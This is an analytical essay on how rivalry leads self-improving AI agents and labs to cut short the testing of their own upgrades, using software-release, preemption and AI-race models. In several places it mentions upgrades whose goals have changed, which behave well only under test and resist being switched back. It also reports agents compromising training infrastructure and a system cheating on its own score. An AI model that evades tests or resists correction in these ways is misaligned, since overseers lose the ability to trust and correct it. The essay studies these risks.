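# When rivalry makes self-improving agents cut short the testing of their own upgrades

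## Why an agent would test its own upgrades, and how a rival raises the cost

A self-improving agent is a system that pursues a goal and can make itself better at pursuing it, either by changing itself or by building a successor. Such changes sometimes go wrong, so the agent has reason to test them before relying on them. Testing takes time, and the delay sets the agent back much more when a rival is competing for the same prize.

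Suppose an AI system designs batteries for a chemical company. It has trained a new version of itself that finds promising compounds about a third faster. Two days of checks on old problems found no faults, and two more weeks would probably expose most of any remaining faults. But a competitor's system is working on the same family of compounds, and whoever files the patent first gets nearly everything. Should the system hand its work to the new version today, or keep testing?

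The new version is an *upgrade*: a change that an agent makes to itself, or a successor that it builds to take over its work. A *trial* is any check of the upgrade before the agent relies on it, whether a benchmark, a code review or a month of supervised use. *Adoption* is the moment when the agent starts to rely on the upgrade, and the *test length* is the time between having the upgrade and adopting it. (Adoption can come well before public release. A company may let a new model write its training code months before any customer sees that model.)

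### What counts as a self-improving agent

Much of the older literature is about a single program that rewrites its own code. In most cases today, a laboratory and its existing models build the next model together. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading AI companies. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), a post from the American think tank FAI, reports OpenAI's claim that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped to engineer itself.

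Accounts from two AI companies show how people and AI divide the work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's model Claude was by May writing more than 80% of the code going into the company's codebase. Claude could match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but lagged well behind them at choosing what to work on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the labour of AI agents in its research organisation at 3.1 workdays for every human workday in mid-August. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

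Der Spiegel (2026) quotes a sceptic named Yang who thinks this is not yet self-improvement, partly because people still pick which piece of code the AI should improve, and partly because AI is not good enough at judging its own results. For testing, the label matters less than who decides when to stop. At present people in the laboratory decide, so it makes sense to treat the laboratory and its models together as "the agent". Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Jack Clark, who thinks that each version of Claude might in the near future build the next without human involvement. The decision to stop testing could then pass to the model as well.

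A research system called AIDE² is closer to the single-program picture. It ran unattended for eight days and kept seven successive improved versions of itself, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field. The improvements carried over to tasks the system had not seen. Hidden tests made it cheat less on its own score but did not stop it from cheating. Nobody has shown that the later versions were better at producing further improvements.

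Checking is already a slow step in AI laboratories. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review has become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer helps, but when Anthropic tried it on old changes, it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat site. As upgrades get cheaper and faster to make, testing probably takes up a growing share of the time between versions, which makes it the obvious place for a hurried developer to save time.

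### The argument for checking first

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) asked whether systems would still behave as intended after many generations of self-improvement. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, gives a short version of the reasoning. A system that picks its actions by how well they serve a goal, even one as harmless as winning at chess, can also choose to change its own software and hardware. A faster algorithm will help a chess system in every later game, so the system has a strong motive to adopt it.

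The same permanence makes a rewrite dangerous, because if it shifts the goal even slightly, the system will spend its entire future pursuing something it does not now value. Omohundro concludes that the system will deliberate carefully before modifying itself and study its own workings in detail. It will also try to make its goals explicit, so that when later versions modify themselves, their changes still serve its present goals.

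One exception involves a rival. An agent in a conflict may gain by giving itself a real desire for revenge, even revenge that harms its own interests, and showing this to its opponent. This makes its threat to retaliate believable and may deter an attack. Omohundro credits the point to Carl Shulman. Competition can therefore give an agent a reason to change its goals on purpose, apart from any reason to hurry.

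The argument for careful testing assumes a system with a fairly stable goal and some ability to predict how a change will affect it. Today's models fit that description loosely at best, and a laboratory fits it better. A bigger gap is that the argument gives a reason to test but no rule for when to stop, so testing "carefully" could take an afternoon or a decade.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, by the legal scholar Salib (2024), implies that an agent would have reason to test an upgrade for a very long time. It argues that a capable AI has the same reasons to fear a stronger version of itself that people have to fear AI. Copying its official goal into the successor does not solve the problem, because training also rewards anything that goes along with the goal. Salib imagines a system that learned to make paper clips and came to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same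 reward, and the successor discovers that casting is quicker and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, which is progress by the official measure but a disaster for the first system, which values bending. The first system could not simply inspect the successor to check its values, because a neural network's values are spread across billions of parameters that are very hard to interpret.

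Salib expects AIs to recognise this danger before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they can make a successor share their goals. Until then, they would hold off on improving themselves, though Salib worries less about some upgrades, such as running the same system on faster hardware. The prediction has not had a fair test, because people currently decide whether the next model goes ahead. Salib concedes that an arms race might override this caution, and Caspar Oesterheld has argued that AIs racing each other might neglect such checks.

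### Lost abilities and changed goals

A *defect* is a harmful fault in an upgrade, either a loss of ability or an unwanted change of goals. The new battery designer might be worse than the old one at predicting which compounds catch fire, or it might care about how many patents it files instead of, like the old one, making batteries that work.

An agent that has only lost an ability still wants what it wanted before, so it has every reason to restore the old version once it notices the loss (unless it needed the lost ability to notice). An agent whose goal has changed no longer has that reason. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books and then acquires the goal of burning them. The changed agent would see restoring the old version as a setback and may well resist. It may also be extremely competent, in which case tests of ability will not expose the change. Anthropic adds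 that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood.

Whether a change of goals is "unwanted" depends on who is choosing. A change that the laboratory's staff welcome might be a defect when judged by the current model's goals, and vice versa. This difference matters little while people decide whether to adopt an upgrade, but it would matter if the model decided.

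A backup can restore a lost ability as long as someone outside the upgrade can still tell that something is wrong and has the power to switch back. It cannot undo what the faulty version did in the meantime. Testing the upgrade without access to the outside world limits that damage, but shows only how it behaves in isolation. The isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

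### What a rival adds

Some defects show up within minutes, but others take a long time to find because it takes many trials to distinguish them from chance. If a new chess program's true win rate against the old one is 51% (ignoring draws), it takes about 10,000 games for that edge to be two standard errors above chance. An upgrade that misbehaves at random, once in 1,000 uses on average, has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trial uses without a fault. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 trial uses.

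While the agent waits, a rival may act first and take all or part of the prize. This is called *preemption*. For example, a couple who want a house surveyed before they buy it may lose it to a buyer who skips the survey.

How much an agent should worry about a rival depends on the rival's *arrival rate*, the chance per unit of time that the rival gets there first, given that it hasn't already. For example, if each minute brings a 10% chance that another driver takes the last free parking space on a street, the space has about a 35% chance of still being free after ten minutes. If it is still free then, the chance of losing it in the next minute is again 10%.

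Some rough numbers show what this does to testing. Say that an upgrade would serve for ten years, so that a week's delay costs about 0.2% of its benefit. It has a 10% chance of a defect, adopting a defective version does as much harm as a sound one does good, and the agent discards any version that it finds defective. With no rival, one more week of trials is worth having if it has better than about a 0.17% chance of catching a defect. Now add a rival with a 5% chance of arriving during that week and leaving the agent with nothing. The week must then have better than about a 4.4% chance of catching a defect, some 25 times as much, although the upgrade and the trials are exactly what they were before. (Making the same comparison at every moment, instead of for a single week, leads to a formula for the best test length.)

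That calculation treats the rival's behavior as fixed, but a real rival is choosing too, and may be holding back to test an upgrade of its own. For example, two bakeries on the same street would both like to open at seven. One tries half past six and catches the early customers, so the other opens at six, and so on until opening any earlier is not worth the lost sleep. They have reached an *equilibrium* when neither can gain by changing its own hours alone. Both may be worse off there than when they opened at seven.

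### Rivals, deadlines and impatience

A rival, a fixed deadline and impatience can all make an agent hurry, but they call for different amounts of testing.

The battery company's rival might file its patent on any day, so every day of trials carries some risk of losing the prize. The rival may also react to the company, either by speeding up when it hears that the company has sped up or by agreeing to slow down.

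Suppose instead that the company has no competitor but must deliver a battery by 30 June or lose its funding. The deadline stays the same however fast the company works. Finishing on 29 June secures the funding just as well as finishing in May, so trials put the funding at risk only if they would run past the deadline.

A company that is merely impatient values a battery this year more than the same battery next year. That value falls slowly and steadily while the company waits, but nobody will take the opportunity away and it has no deadline.

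Rivalry is easy to confuse with impatience because the two can be mathematically equivalent. If an agent has a constant 5% chance each week of losing the prize to a rival, and nothing else is at stake, it values a future prize exactly as if it discounted all future gains by 5% a week. The equivalence no longer holds if being beaten does harm beyond the loss of the prize, or if the rival responds to what the agent does.

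AI laboratories face pressure to hurry both from rivals and from their own goals. Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research, and Fortune (2026) reports that many AI companies are pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Anthropic warns that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. But OpenAI set itself the target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and missing it by a month would not by itself mean that a rival wins. Wanting new medicines sooner is impatience rather than rivalry, though it may be a good reason to hurry.

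Whether less testing is the better choice for an agent depends on what it could have known when it stopped. It has to weigh how likely a defect was, and how much another week of testing would have revealed, against how close the rival really was. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the agent chose well, because a company that skips its trials may get a sound upgrade by luck, and a sensible amount of testing can still miss a defect. An agent that treats a deadline it set itself as a rival gives up safety for no benefit. This standard covers only the agent's own interests, so a short trial can meet it even when other people bear much of the risk.

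## How long one agent should test when a rival may arrive first

Software companies have long faced a milder form of this choice. Another week of testing finds more bugs, but the product earns nothing that week. From about 1980, statisticians and engineers worked out when a company should stop testing and ship. Their results apply to a self-improving agent with two changes. The main drawback of waiting is now the risk of losing to a rival, and the agent is testing for one possible defect, which may be serious, instead of many small bugs.

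### When to stop testing software

Okumoto and Goel published a formula for the best release date in 1980. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, restate it with three costs: fixing a fault during testing (c₁), fixing one after release (c₂, which is higher), and testing for one more unit of time (c₃). Tests find faults quickly at first and then more and more slowly, because fewer remain to be found. The company should stop when the faults it expects to find next no longer save enough to pay for finding them. If the program starts with about a faults, and tests find each one at a rate b, the best test length is

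(1/b) · ln[a·b·(c₂ − c₁)/c₃]

In Nagaraju and Fiondella's example, a fault costs $100 to fix during testing and $15,000 after release, and testing costs $20 per unit of time. Finding a fault early saves $14,900, so testing pays for itself as long as it finds more than about one fault per 745 units of time.

In *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009) point out that c₃ can include the cost of delivering late. If testing or late delivery costs enough, the best test length is zero. So a company can have good reason to skip testing even when no rival is about to take the whole market.

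Dalal and Mallows (1988) give a rule for when to stop testing that depends on how many bugs the tests have found so far. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a note that shares the title of their paper, tries the rule on a simulated program with 1,250 bugs. Each bug takes an average of 50 days of testing to find, and finding it before release saves a fifth of the cost of a day's testing. The rule stops the tests after 82 days, with 989 bugs found and about 261 remaining. If each early find saved the full cost of a day's testing, the rule would leave about 52.

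Under both rules, the number of bugs at release depends on the costs and on how fast tests find bugs, but not on how many bugs there were to begin with. A buggier program gets a longer test and then ships in about the same condition as a cleaner one. (The exception is a program so clean that it needs no tests at all.)

These rules are harder to use than they look because the company has to estimate the number of faults and the detection rate while it is still testing. Dalal and Mallows first assumed a known detection rate, then dropped that assumption in *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990). Nagaraju and Fiondella tested the Okumoto–Goel formula on a published record of 397 faults, updating the estimates as the data came in. A company that shipped as soon as the formula's stopping condition was met would have paid 21% more than the lowest possible cost.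 Shipping about 40 checks later would have cut the excess to 0.3%, though nobody could have known the right number of checks in advance. Fluctuating estimates are likely to meet the stopping condition early by chance, so a company that stops the first time this happens will tend to stop too soon.

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a firm that weighs the benefit of releasing a product early against the cost of patching it later. A patch costs about the same to write for a thousand customers as for a million, so a firm with a larger market has more reason to release a buggy product early and fix it later. Even so, a monopolist releases later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, presumably because customers keep some of the benefit of having the product sooner. The 2003 working paper adds a competitor. The firm whose product customers value more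 then always releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, and spends more on patches.

Competition therefore shortens testing in this model, which might even be an improvement. But the result depends on repairs being cheap and on customers bearing part of the harm until defects are fixed. *Patching the Cloud* notes that a vendor that runs the software itself bears more of the cost of defects. An agent that adopts its own upgrade is in a similar position, and if the defect is a change of goals, the upgraded agent may also resist the patch.

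### A model of one agent and one rival

The following model is an original illustration rather than a published result, though its parts are standard. Take the battery company again. Before any trials, its new version has a probability q of containing a defect (the *initial defect probability*). The company chooses in advance to test for T days and repairs whatever it finds. The probability that a defect remains at the end is

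q · exp(−δT)

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The *detection rate* δ is how fast trials reduce the chance that a defect remains. At δ = 0.1 a day, that chance halves about once a week.

A rival arrives at a constant rate λ, so the probability that the company is still first after T days is exp(−λT). Economists have long described rivals by an arrival rate, as Kamien and Schwartz (1974) did in *Risky R & D with Rivalry*.

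The company gains V if it adopts a sound version first and loses L if it adopts a defective one. If the rival arrives first, the company loses D. (In Kamien and Schwartz's model a preempted firm gets no reward but suffers no further harm, so D = 0.) The expected payoff from planning to test for T days is

exp(−λT) · [V + D − (V + L) · q · exp(−δT)] − D

The bracket is how much better off the company is, on average, if it adopts the version than if the rival adopts first. If the version is sound, adopting it leaves the company V + D better off than being preempted. A defect turns the gain of V into a loss of L, which reduces that advantage by V + L.

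Now consider one more day of trials. It removes a fraction δ of the remaining defect probability, and each unit of that probability costs V + L. It also brings a chance λ of losing everything in the bracket. The company should stop when these two amounts are equal, which happens when the remaining defect probability has fallen to

accepted risk = [λ/(λ + δ)] · [(V + D)/(V + L)]

The best test length is then (1/δ) · ln(q/accepted risk). If q is no higher than the accepted risk, the company should skip the trials.

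The formula for the accepted risk does not contain q. So, as with the software rules, a worse starting point makes the trials longer but leaves the same risk at the end, unless the company skips the trials.

The first factor, λ/(λ + δ), is the chance that, if there is a defect, the rival arrives before the trials find it. The second factor compares what the company stands to lose from preemption with what it stands to lose from a defect. If losing the race is as bad as adopting a defect (D = L), the second factor is one and the accepted risk is λ/(λ + δ). Every outcome except a sound adoption is then equally bad, so the company maximises its chance of a sound adoption, and the size of V makes no difference.

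Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* has the same form but no rival. Humanity chooses when to deploy a superintelligent system, and other dangers could drive it extinct while it waits. Extinction is equally bad from either cause. If the deployment risk falls by 10% a year and the other dangers carry a 0.1% risk a year, humanity should deploy when the deployment risk is down to about 1%. By the same formula, a government that put the danger to itself at 1% a year would deploy at about 9%. Binder concludes from this gap that sharing a safety technique could increase the overall danger if it made deployment safe enough for a selfish actor but not yet for humanity.

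### Numbers for the battery company

Suppose q = 0.2, δ = 0.1 a day, V = 1 and L = 4. Adopting the version without trials is then worth zero on average, because an 80% chance of gaining 1 cancels a 20% chance of losing 4. The table gives the best plan for rivals with different average arrival times. A "100-day rival" takes 100 days to arrive on average, so λ = 0.01 a day.

| Loss from preemption (D) | Rival | Best test length | Accepted risk | Expected payoff |
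|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000-day | 46 days | 0.2% | 0.95 |
| 0 | 100-day | 24 days | 1.8% | 0.72 |
| 0 | 10-day | 6.9 days | 10% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1,000-day | 30 days | 1.0% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 100-day | 7.9 days | 9.1% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 40-day or closer | none | 20% (untested) | 0 |

With the 100-day rival and D = 0, the company risks almost nothing by waiting on the first day, because the untested version is worth nothing even if the rival doesn't arrive first. By day 24 the version is worth 0.91, and waiting another day puts 1% of that at risk, or about 0.009. Another day of trials would cut the defect risk by about 0.18 percentage points, which is also worth about 0.009, so the company stops testing.

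Even with the best plan, the company loses the race during its trials about 21% of the time against the 100-day rival and half of the time against the 10-day rival. This risk makes the upgrade worth less. If the upgrade had cost 0.5 to build, the company would have built it without a rival but not with a 10-day rival. Kamien and Schwartz likewise found that the threat of a rival can deter a firm from a research project it would otherwise have pursued.

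Raising D, the loss from preemption, from 0 to 4 shortens the trials from 24 days to 7.9 when the rival's average arrival time is 100 days. With D = 0, that average would have to fall to 12 days to shorten the trials as much. With D = 4, the company skips the trials once the rival's average arrival time is 40 days or less. With D = 0, it always does at least a little testing in this example, though the amount shrinks towards zero as the rival gets closer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proves a similar limit for a developer that holds back an AI model so that defenders can prepare before an adversary gets a substitute. The best delay shrinks to zero as the adversary's arrival rate grows.

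A high D can also make the company adopt a version that it expects to do harm. Suppose the initial defect probability is 50%, D is 4 and the company faces a 20-day rival. It should test for about four days and then adopt with a 33% chance of a defect. The company loses 0.67 on average by adopting then, but it would lose 4 if it were preempted. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a comparable result for two competitors who respond to each other.

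All of this assumes that the company knows how close its rival is, which it usually won't. In the earlier case of D = 0 and q = 0.2, a company that thinks it faces a 10-day rival when it really faces a 100-day one stops testing after 6.9 days and gets an expected payoff of 0.47 instead of 0.72. If it makes the opposite mistake, it tests for 24 days against a 10-day rival and gets 0.08 instead of 0.25. Exaggerating the threat loses more in absolute terms here, but underestimating it loses a larger share of the achievable payoff. So assuming the worst isn't a safe choice for a company that is unsure about its rival.

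As trials get faster, the time the company spends on them first rises and then falls. With D = 4 and a 100-day rival, the company skips the trials if δ is 0.04 a day or less. It tests for 3.6 days at 0.05, 7.9 days at 0.1, and 3 days at 1. Very slow trials find too little to be worth the wait, while very fast ones are soon finished. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) finds the same pattern for a decision-maker who chooses when to launch superintelligence on behalf of people alive today, with the longest delays when safety improves at an intermediate-to-slow pace. That model has no rival, but people keep dying of disease and old age while they wait.

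### Defects that trials cannot find

In the model, the company can make the defect probability as low as it likes by testing for long enough, but real trials can't reduce it below some minimum. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, note that all but the most trivial programs have vastly more possible combinations of inputs than anyone could test. A defect that appears only in circumstances the trials can't reproduce will survive any amount of testing. An unwanted change of goals could be such a defect if the new version behaves well whenever it is being tested.

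Suppose that hidden defects, which trials cannot find, account for 5 of the 20 percentage points of defect probability. With D = 0 and a 100-day rival, the best test length is still 24 days. The trials can find fewer defects, but the version is also worth less, so the company has less to lose by waiting, and in this example the two effects cancel. The risk at adoption rises from 1.8% to 6.4%. With D = 4, the company tests for 5.5 days instead of 7.9, and the risk rises from 9.1% to 13.6%. Hidden defects can thus give an agent a reason to test less, because trials cannot detect as much of the danger. If hidden defects alone have a probability above 20% and D = 0, the company should never adopt the version.

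The detection rate also probably falls as testing goes on, because easy defects turn up first. Bostrom assumes that safety improves very quickly in the first weeks or months after a system exists, when researchers can study the system itself, and much more slowly later. The stopping formula still works if δ is the detection rate on the day of the decision, provided that the rate does not rise again later. This pattern makes a short trial more likely to be worthwhile, even against a close rival, but a very long one harder to justify.

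A developer may also do better to save some safety work for later versions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing for safety research early with pausing late. Early findings protect more of the later development, but they lose more of their value before a given later model arrives, and a developer may learn more from studying a more capable system.

### When the company does not know q

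Uncertainty about q, the initial defect probability, doesn't by itself change how long the company should test, because the expected payoff depends only on q's average. Suppose the company thinks q is either 5% or 35%, with equal odds, so the average is 20%. If it couldn't learn from the trials which was right, it should test for 24 days, just as it would if it knew q was 20% (with D = 0 and a 100-day rival). If it could find out quickly, it should test for about 10 days if q was 5% and 30 if q was 35%, accepting the same 1.8% risk in both cases.

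A real company can do better than the model by adjusting T as test results come in instead of fixing it in advance. The right adjustment depends on how defects occur. If the version can contain at most one defect, and the company finds and repairs it on day three, it should adopt the version that day. But if defects tend to occur together, as in ordinary software, finding one early suggests that more remain. Dalal and Mallows' rule therefore extends testing when many bugs turn up.

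Bostrom models a decision-maker who doesn't initially know whether the risk of catastrophe is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. A system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its current risk. The tests are crude and can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they help identify clearly terrible systems. The best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and wait after repeated failures. This only helps if whoever decides is willing to wait when the tests go badly.

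### Adoption that the company can reverse

If the company can return to the old version, a defect does less harm. Lowering L from 4 to 0.5, with D = 0 and a 100-day rival, cuts the best test length from 24 days to 12 and raises the accepted risk to 6.1%. At that lower L, the company skips the trials if a rival takes 23 days or less to arrive. Weeds's *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* gives the general principle that the option to wait has a value of its own when an investment is uncertain and a firm can't undo it. An agent that can easily undo its upgrade therefore gives up less by acting now.

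But the average loss from a defect can be high even if most defects are easy to reverse. Suppose that nine defects in ten cause a loss of 0.5 because the company notices them and switches back, while the tenth causes a loss of 40 because the new version has changed its goals and prevents the switch. The average L is then 4.45, and the best test length is about 25 days, slightly longer than in the original example. So a good backup system justifies much shorter trials only if the company is confident it will still be able to use it.

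### Discounting and changes in the arrival rate

With no rival, λ and the accepted risk are both zero, so the company would test forever, because each further day removes a little more risk and has no downside. The software models avoid this by including a cost for each day of testing. Discounting later gains would also avoid it.

At a discount rate of 10% a year, the battery company with no rival should test for 59 days and accept a defect risk of about 1 in 1,800. With a 100-day rival and D = 0, the same discount rate shortens the trials only from 24.0 days to 23.7. When tests take days or weeks, discounting is a weak reason to hurry compared with a rival who may take everything within months.

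In Kamien and Schwartz's equations, where D = 0, the discount rate and the arrival rate add together. When being preempted does harm (D > 0), discounting can lengthen the trials, because later losses count for less. In this model, it does so when λD is larger than δV. Bostrom finds a similar reversal. Discounting delays the launch of superintelligence if the launch would only make lives longer, but speeds it up if it would also make them much better.

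The constant arrival rate is a simplification. *Rivalry and the Timing of Innovation* (Fethke and Birch, 1982) describes it as the usual assumption in work on product innovation and offers an alternative for markets with many rivals. Constant rates are convenient because the rates of independent rivals add up, so ten rivals that each take 100 days on average to arrive put the company under the same pressure as one that takes 10 days on average.

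If the arrival rate changes over time, the risk the company accepts at any moment depends on the rate at that moment, though the company also has to look ahead. If a rival can't finish in the next two weeks but could finish on any day after that, the company should test for the full two weeks, when it can't be beaten, and then apply the formula. The arrival rate may also change as the agent improves, or because the rival hears that the company has shortened its trials and shortens its own.

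## What happens when both rivals choose how long to test

If two companies keep shortening their trials in response to each other, whether they end up not testing at all depends largely on how bad it is to come second.

### Two battery companies

Suppose that the battery company's rival has the same technology and the same payoffs. When one company finishes an upgrade, the other still needs ten days on average to finish its own, and then it runs trials. So a company that tests for 30 days looks like a 40-day rival, and one that skips its trials looks like a 10-day rival. Each company faces an arrival rate of

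λ = 1/(10 + the rival's test length)

The other numbers stay as they were: q = 0.2, δ = 0.1 a day, V = 1 and L = 4. With D = 0, the formula for a single agent becomes

best test length = 10 · ln(2 + 0.1 · the rival's test length)

Say both companies start out testing for 30 days. Against a 40-day rival, the best test length is only 16.1 days. Once both have cut to 16.1, the best length falls to 12.8, then 11.9, and they settle at an equilibrium near 11.5. Two companies that began with no testing would reach the same equilibrium, lengthening their tests to 6.9 days, then 9.9, and eventually about 11.5.

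The defect risk at adoption rises from 1% to 6.4%, and neither company is more likely to win, because both have sped up equally. The average value of winning falls from 0.95 to 0.68. Since each company wins half the time, its expected value falls from 0.48 to 0.34. Both would gain from an agreement to stay at 30 days, but either could do even better by breaking it.

If coming second also does harm, the outcome is worse. With D = 0.5, the companies settle at 5.2 days of testing and a 12% risk. With D = 1, they cut testing from 30 days to 9.2, then 3.8, then 1.7, and finally to none, which leaves the full 20% risk. Each then expects to lose 0.5, compared with about 0.02 if both had kept testing for 30 days.

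This is close to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses that game to set out the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work), then argues against that case. The battery companies' situation differs in that, with D = 0, each wants to test for longer if the other does. Believable news that its rival is being careful would therefore make a company more careful too.

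So far, a defect has hurt only the company that adopts it. Some defects are a *shared hazard*, a danger that harms every competitor, whichever of them triggers it. Suppose that a defective version lowers each company's payoff by 4, whichever adopts it, and that coming second does no other harm. The companies then test for less time, settling at 5.7 days instead of 11.5, and the risk rises to 11%. A company's own defects hurt it no more than before, but coming second now exposes it to the rival's defects too, so coming first matters more.

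### Testing in secret

The constant arrival rate is a rough approximation here, because a rival that has no upgrade yet and always tests for 11.5 days can't arrive tomorrow.

The answer changes if the companies work in secret. Suppose each has a constant 10% chance per day of finishing its upgrade, and neither can see whether the other has finished. A rival that tests for an extra day adopts a day later, but once the race has been going for a while, the chance that it adopts today, given that it hasn't yet, is still 10% however long it tests. Neither company therefore has a reason to change its testing when the other does, and there is no downward spiral. Each treats the other as a 10-day rival. With D = 0 they test for 6.9 days and accept a 10% risk, which is worse than where the spiral ended. With D = 1 they still don't test at all.

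*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) studies a more general version of this problem. Two researchers have breakthroughs in private, and each decides how long to let an idea mature before disclosing it and claiming priority. An idea gains value as it matures, but the other researcher may publish first. When the two researchers are alike, the race has exactly one equilibrium, which balances how fast the idea is gaining value against how often the opponent has breakthroughs. In the battery example with D = 0, the new version is worth 0.5 on day 6.9 and is gaining 10% a day, which matches the 10% daily chance of losing everything.

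Bobtcheff and colleagues find that quality responds in contrasting ways when researchers get better at discovering ideas and when they get better at developing them. The battery example shows how this can happen. If both companies find upgrades twice as fast, they test for 4.1 days and the risk rises from 10% to 13%. If their trials run twice as fast instead, they test for 5.5 days and the risk falls to 6.7%.

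They also find that the more efficient researcher always lets ideas mature for longer than a less efficient opponent does. If one battery company finds upgrades twice as fast as the other, it still tests for 6.9 days, because its rival is no faster than before. The slower company tests for only 4.1 days. So the weaker competitor may be more likely to skip trials.

### A race that the least careful team can win

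An older model leaves out time and treats safety as a single choice. In *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

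The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 0.1, a team can make up for any lack of skill by giving up a tenth of its safety. If μ is 10, even giving up all its safety will rarely decide the race.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster. (For the battery company, the corresponding quantity is (V + D)/(V + L), the second factor in its accepted risk.)

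Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so that all choose the same s. One team considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and letting another team win is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es. The gain is therefore ε · es/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work. The loss is ε/n.

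In equilibrium the two are equal, which gives

s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. More teams or more enmity mean less safety, and a larger role for skill means more.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk. A team's safety matters only if it wins, so a team that expects to lose gives up little by cutting it.

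If all teams know each other's capabilities, the outcome depends on the best team's lead Δ over the second. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team must set its own safety at least Δ lower to overtake. Overtaking would be worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e.

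Armstrong and colleagues calculate the overall risk by averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have. The table shows results calculated from their formulas for two teams.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Disaster risk, μ = 2, e = 1 | Disaster risk, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 42% | 67% |

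### Why knowing more can be dangerous

In the first example (μ = 2, e = 1), teams that know nothing choose complete safety. Each has an even chance of winning, so it is quite likely to need any safety it gives up.

Once each team knows its own capability x, it chooses safety s = x/2. The better of two capabilities between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and disaster follows a third of the time. Safety can't exceed 1, so a strong team can't make up for this with extra safety.

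When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. Three times out of four, the winner leads by less than 1 and cuts its safety to protect that lead. For example, a team that leads by 0.2 has a safety level of 0.2.

At high enmity, public knowledge is also worse than private knowledge if skill matters a lot. The winner is reckless under private knowledge only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows, but under public knowledge the winner is reckless whenever the top two teams are close in skill, which remains fairly common.

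Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if both enmity and μ are low, as in the table's last column, though knowing nothing is still safest. Armstrong and colleagues thought that knowing nothing was close to the real situation in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. The no-knowledge case is a poor description of companies that publish test scores for each new model.

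Extra teams make the race more dangerous if capabilities are either public or entirely unknown. If capabilities are private, the effect depends on μ. At e = 0.5 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44%. At μ = 5, it lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to gamble.

### Adding luck and laggards

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the leading team is more likely to win but can still lose. A number m, the *decisiveness* of the race, determines how much a lead improves a team's chances. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a team a 65% chance of winning a two-team race.

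This changes the result on information. In the main example (μ = 1.44, e = 0.9), public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, a small lead gains a team too little to justify giving up much safety, so close rivals stop undercutting each other. The original warning about publicity therefore applies much more narrowly, since research usually involves a good deal of luck. Private knowledge is still at least as dangerous as no knowledge.

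Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the late 1950s as an example of the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, with hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 and the Soviets had 4. This is a good example of a country hurrying because of a rival's imaginary lead, but building many missiles isn't the same as skipping their tests.

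They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs risky tests too, both sides choose less safety, because each bears the full loss of speed from its own precautions but shares the benefit with the other side.

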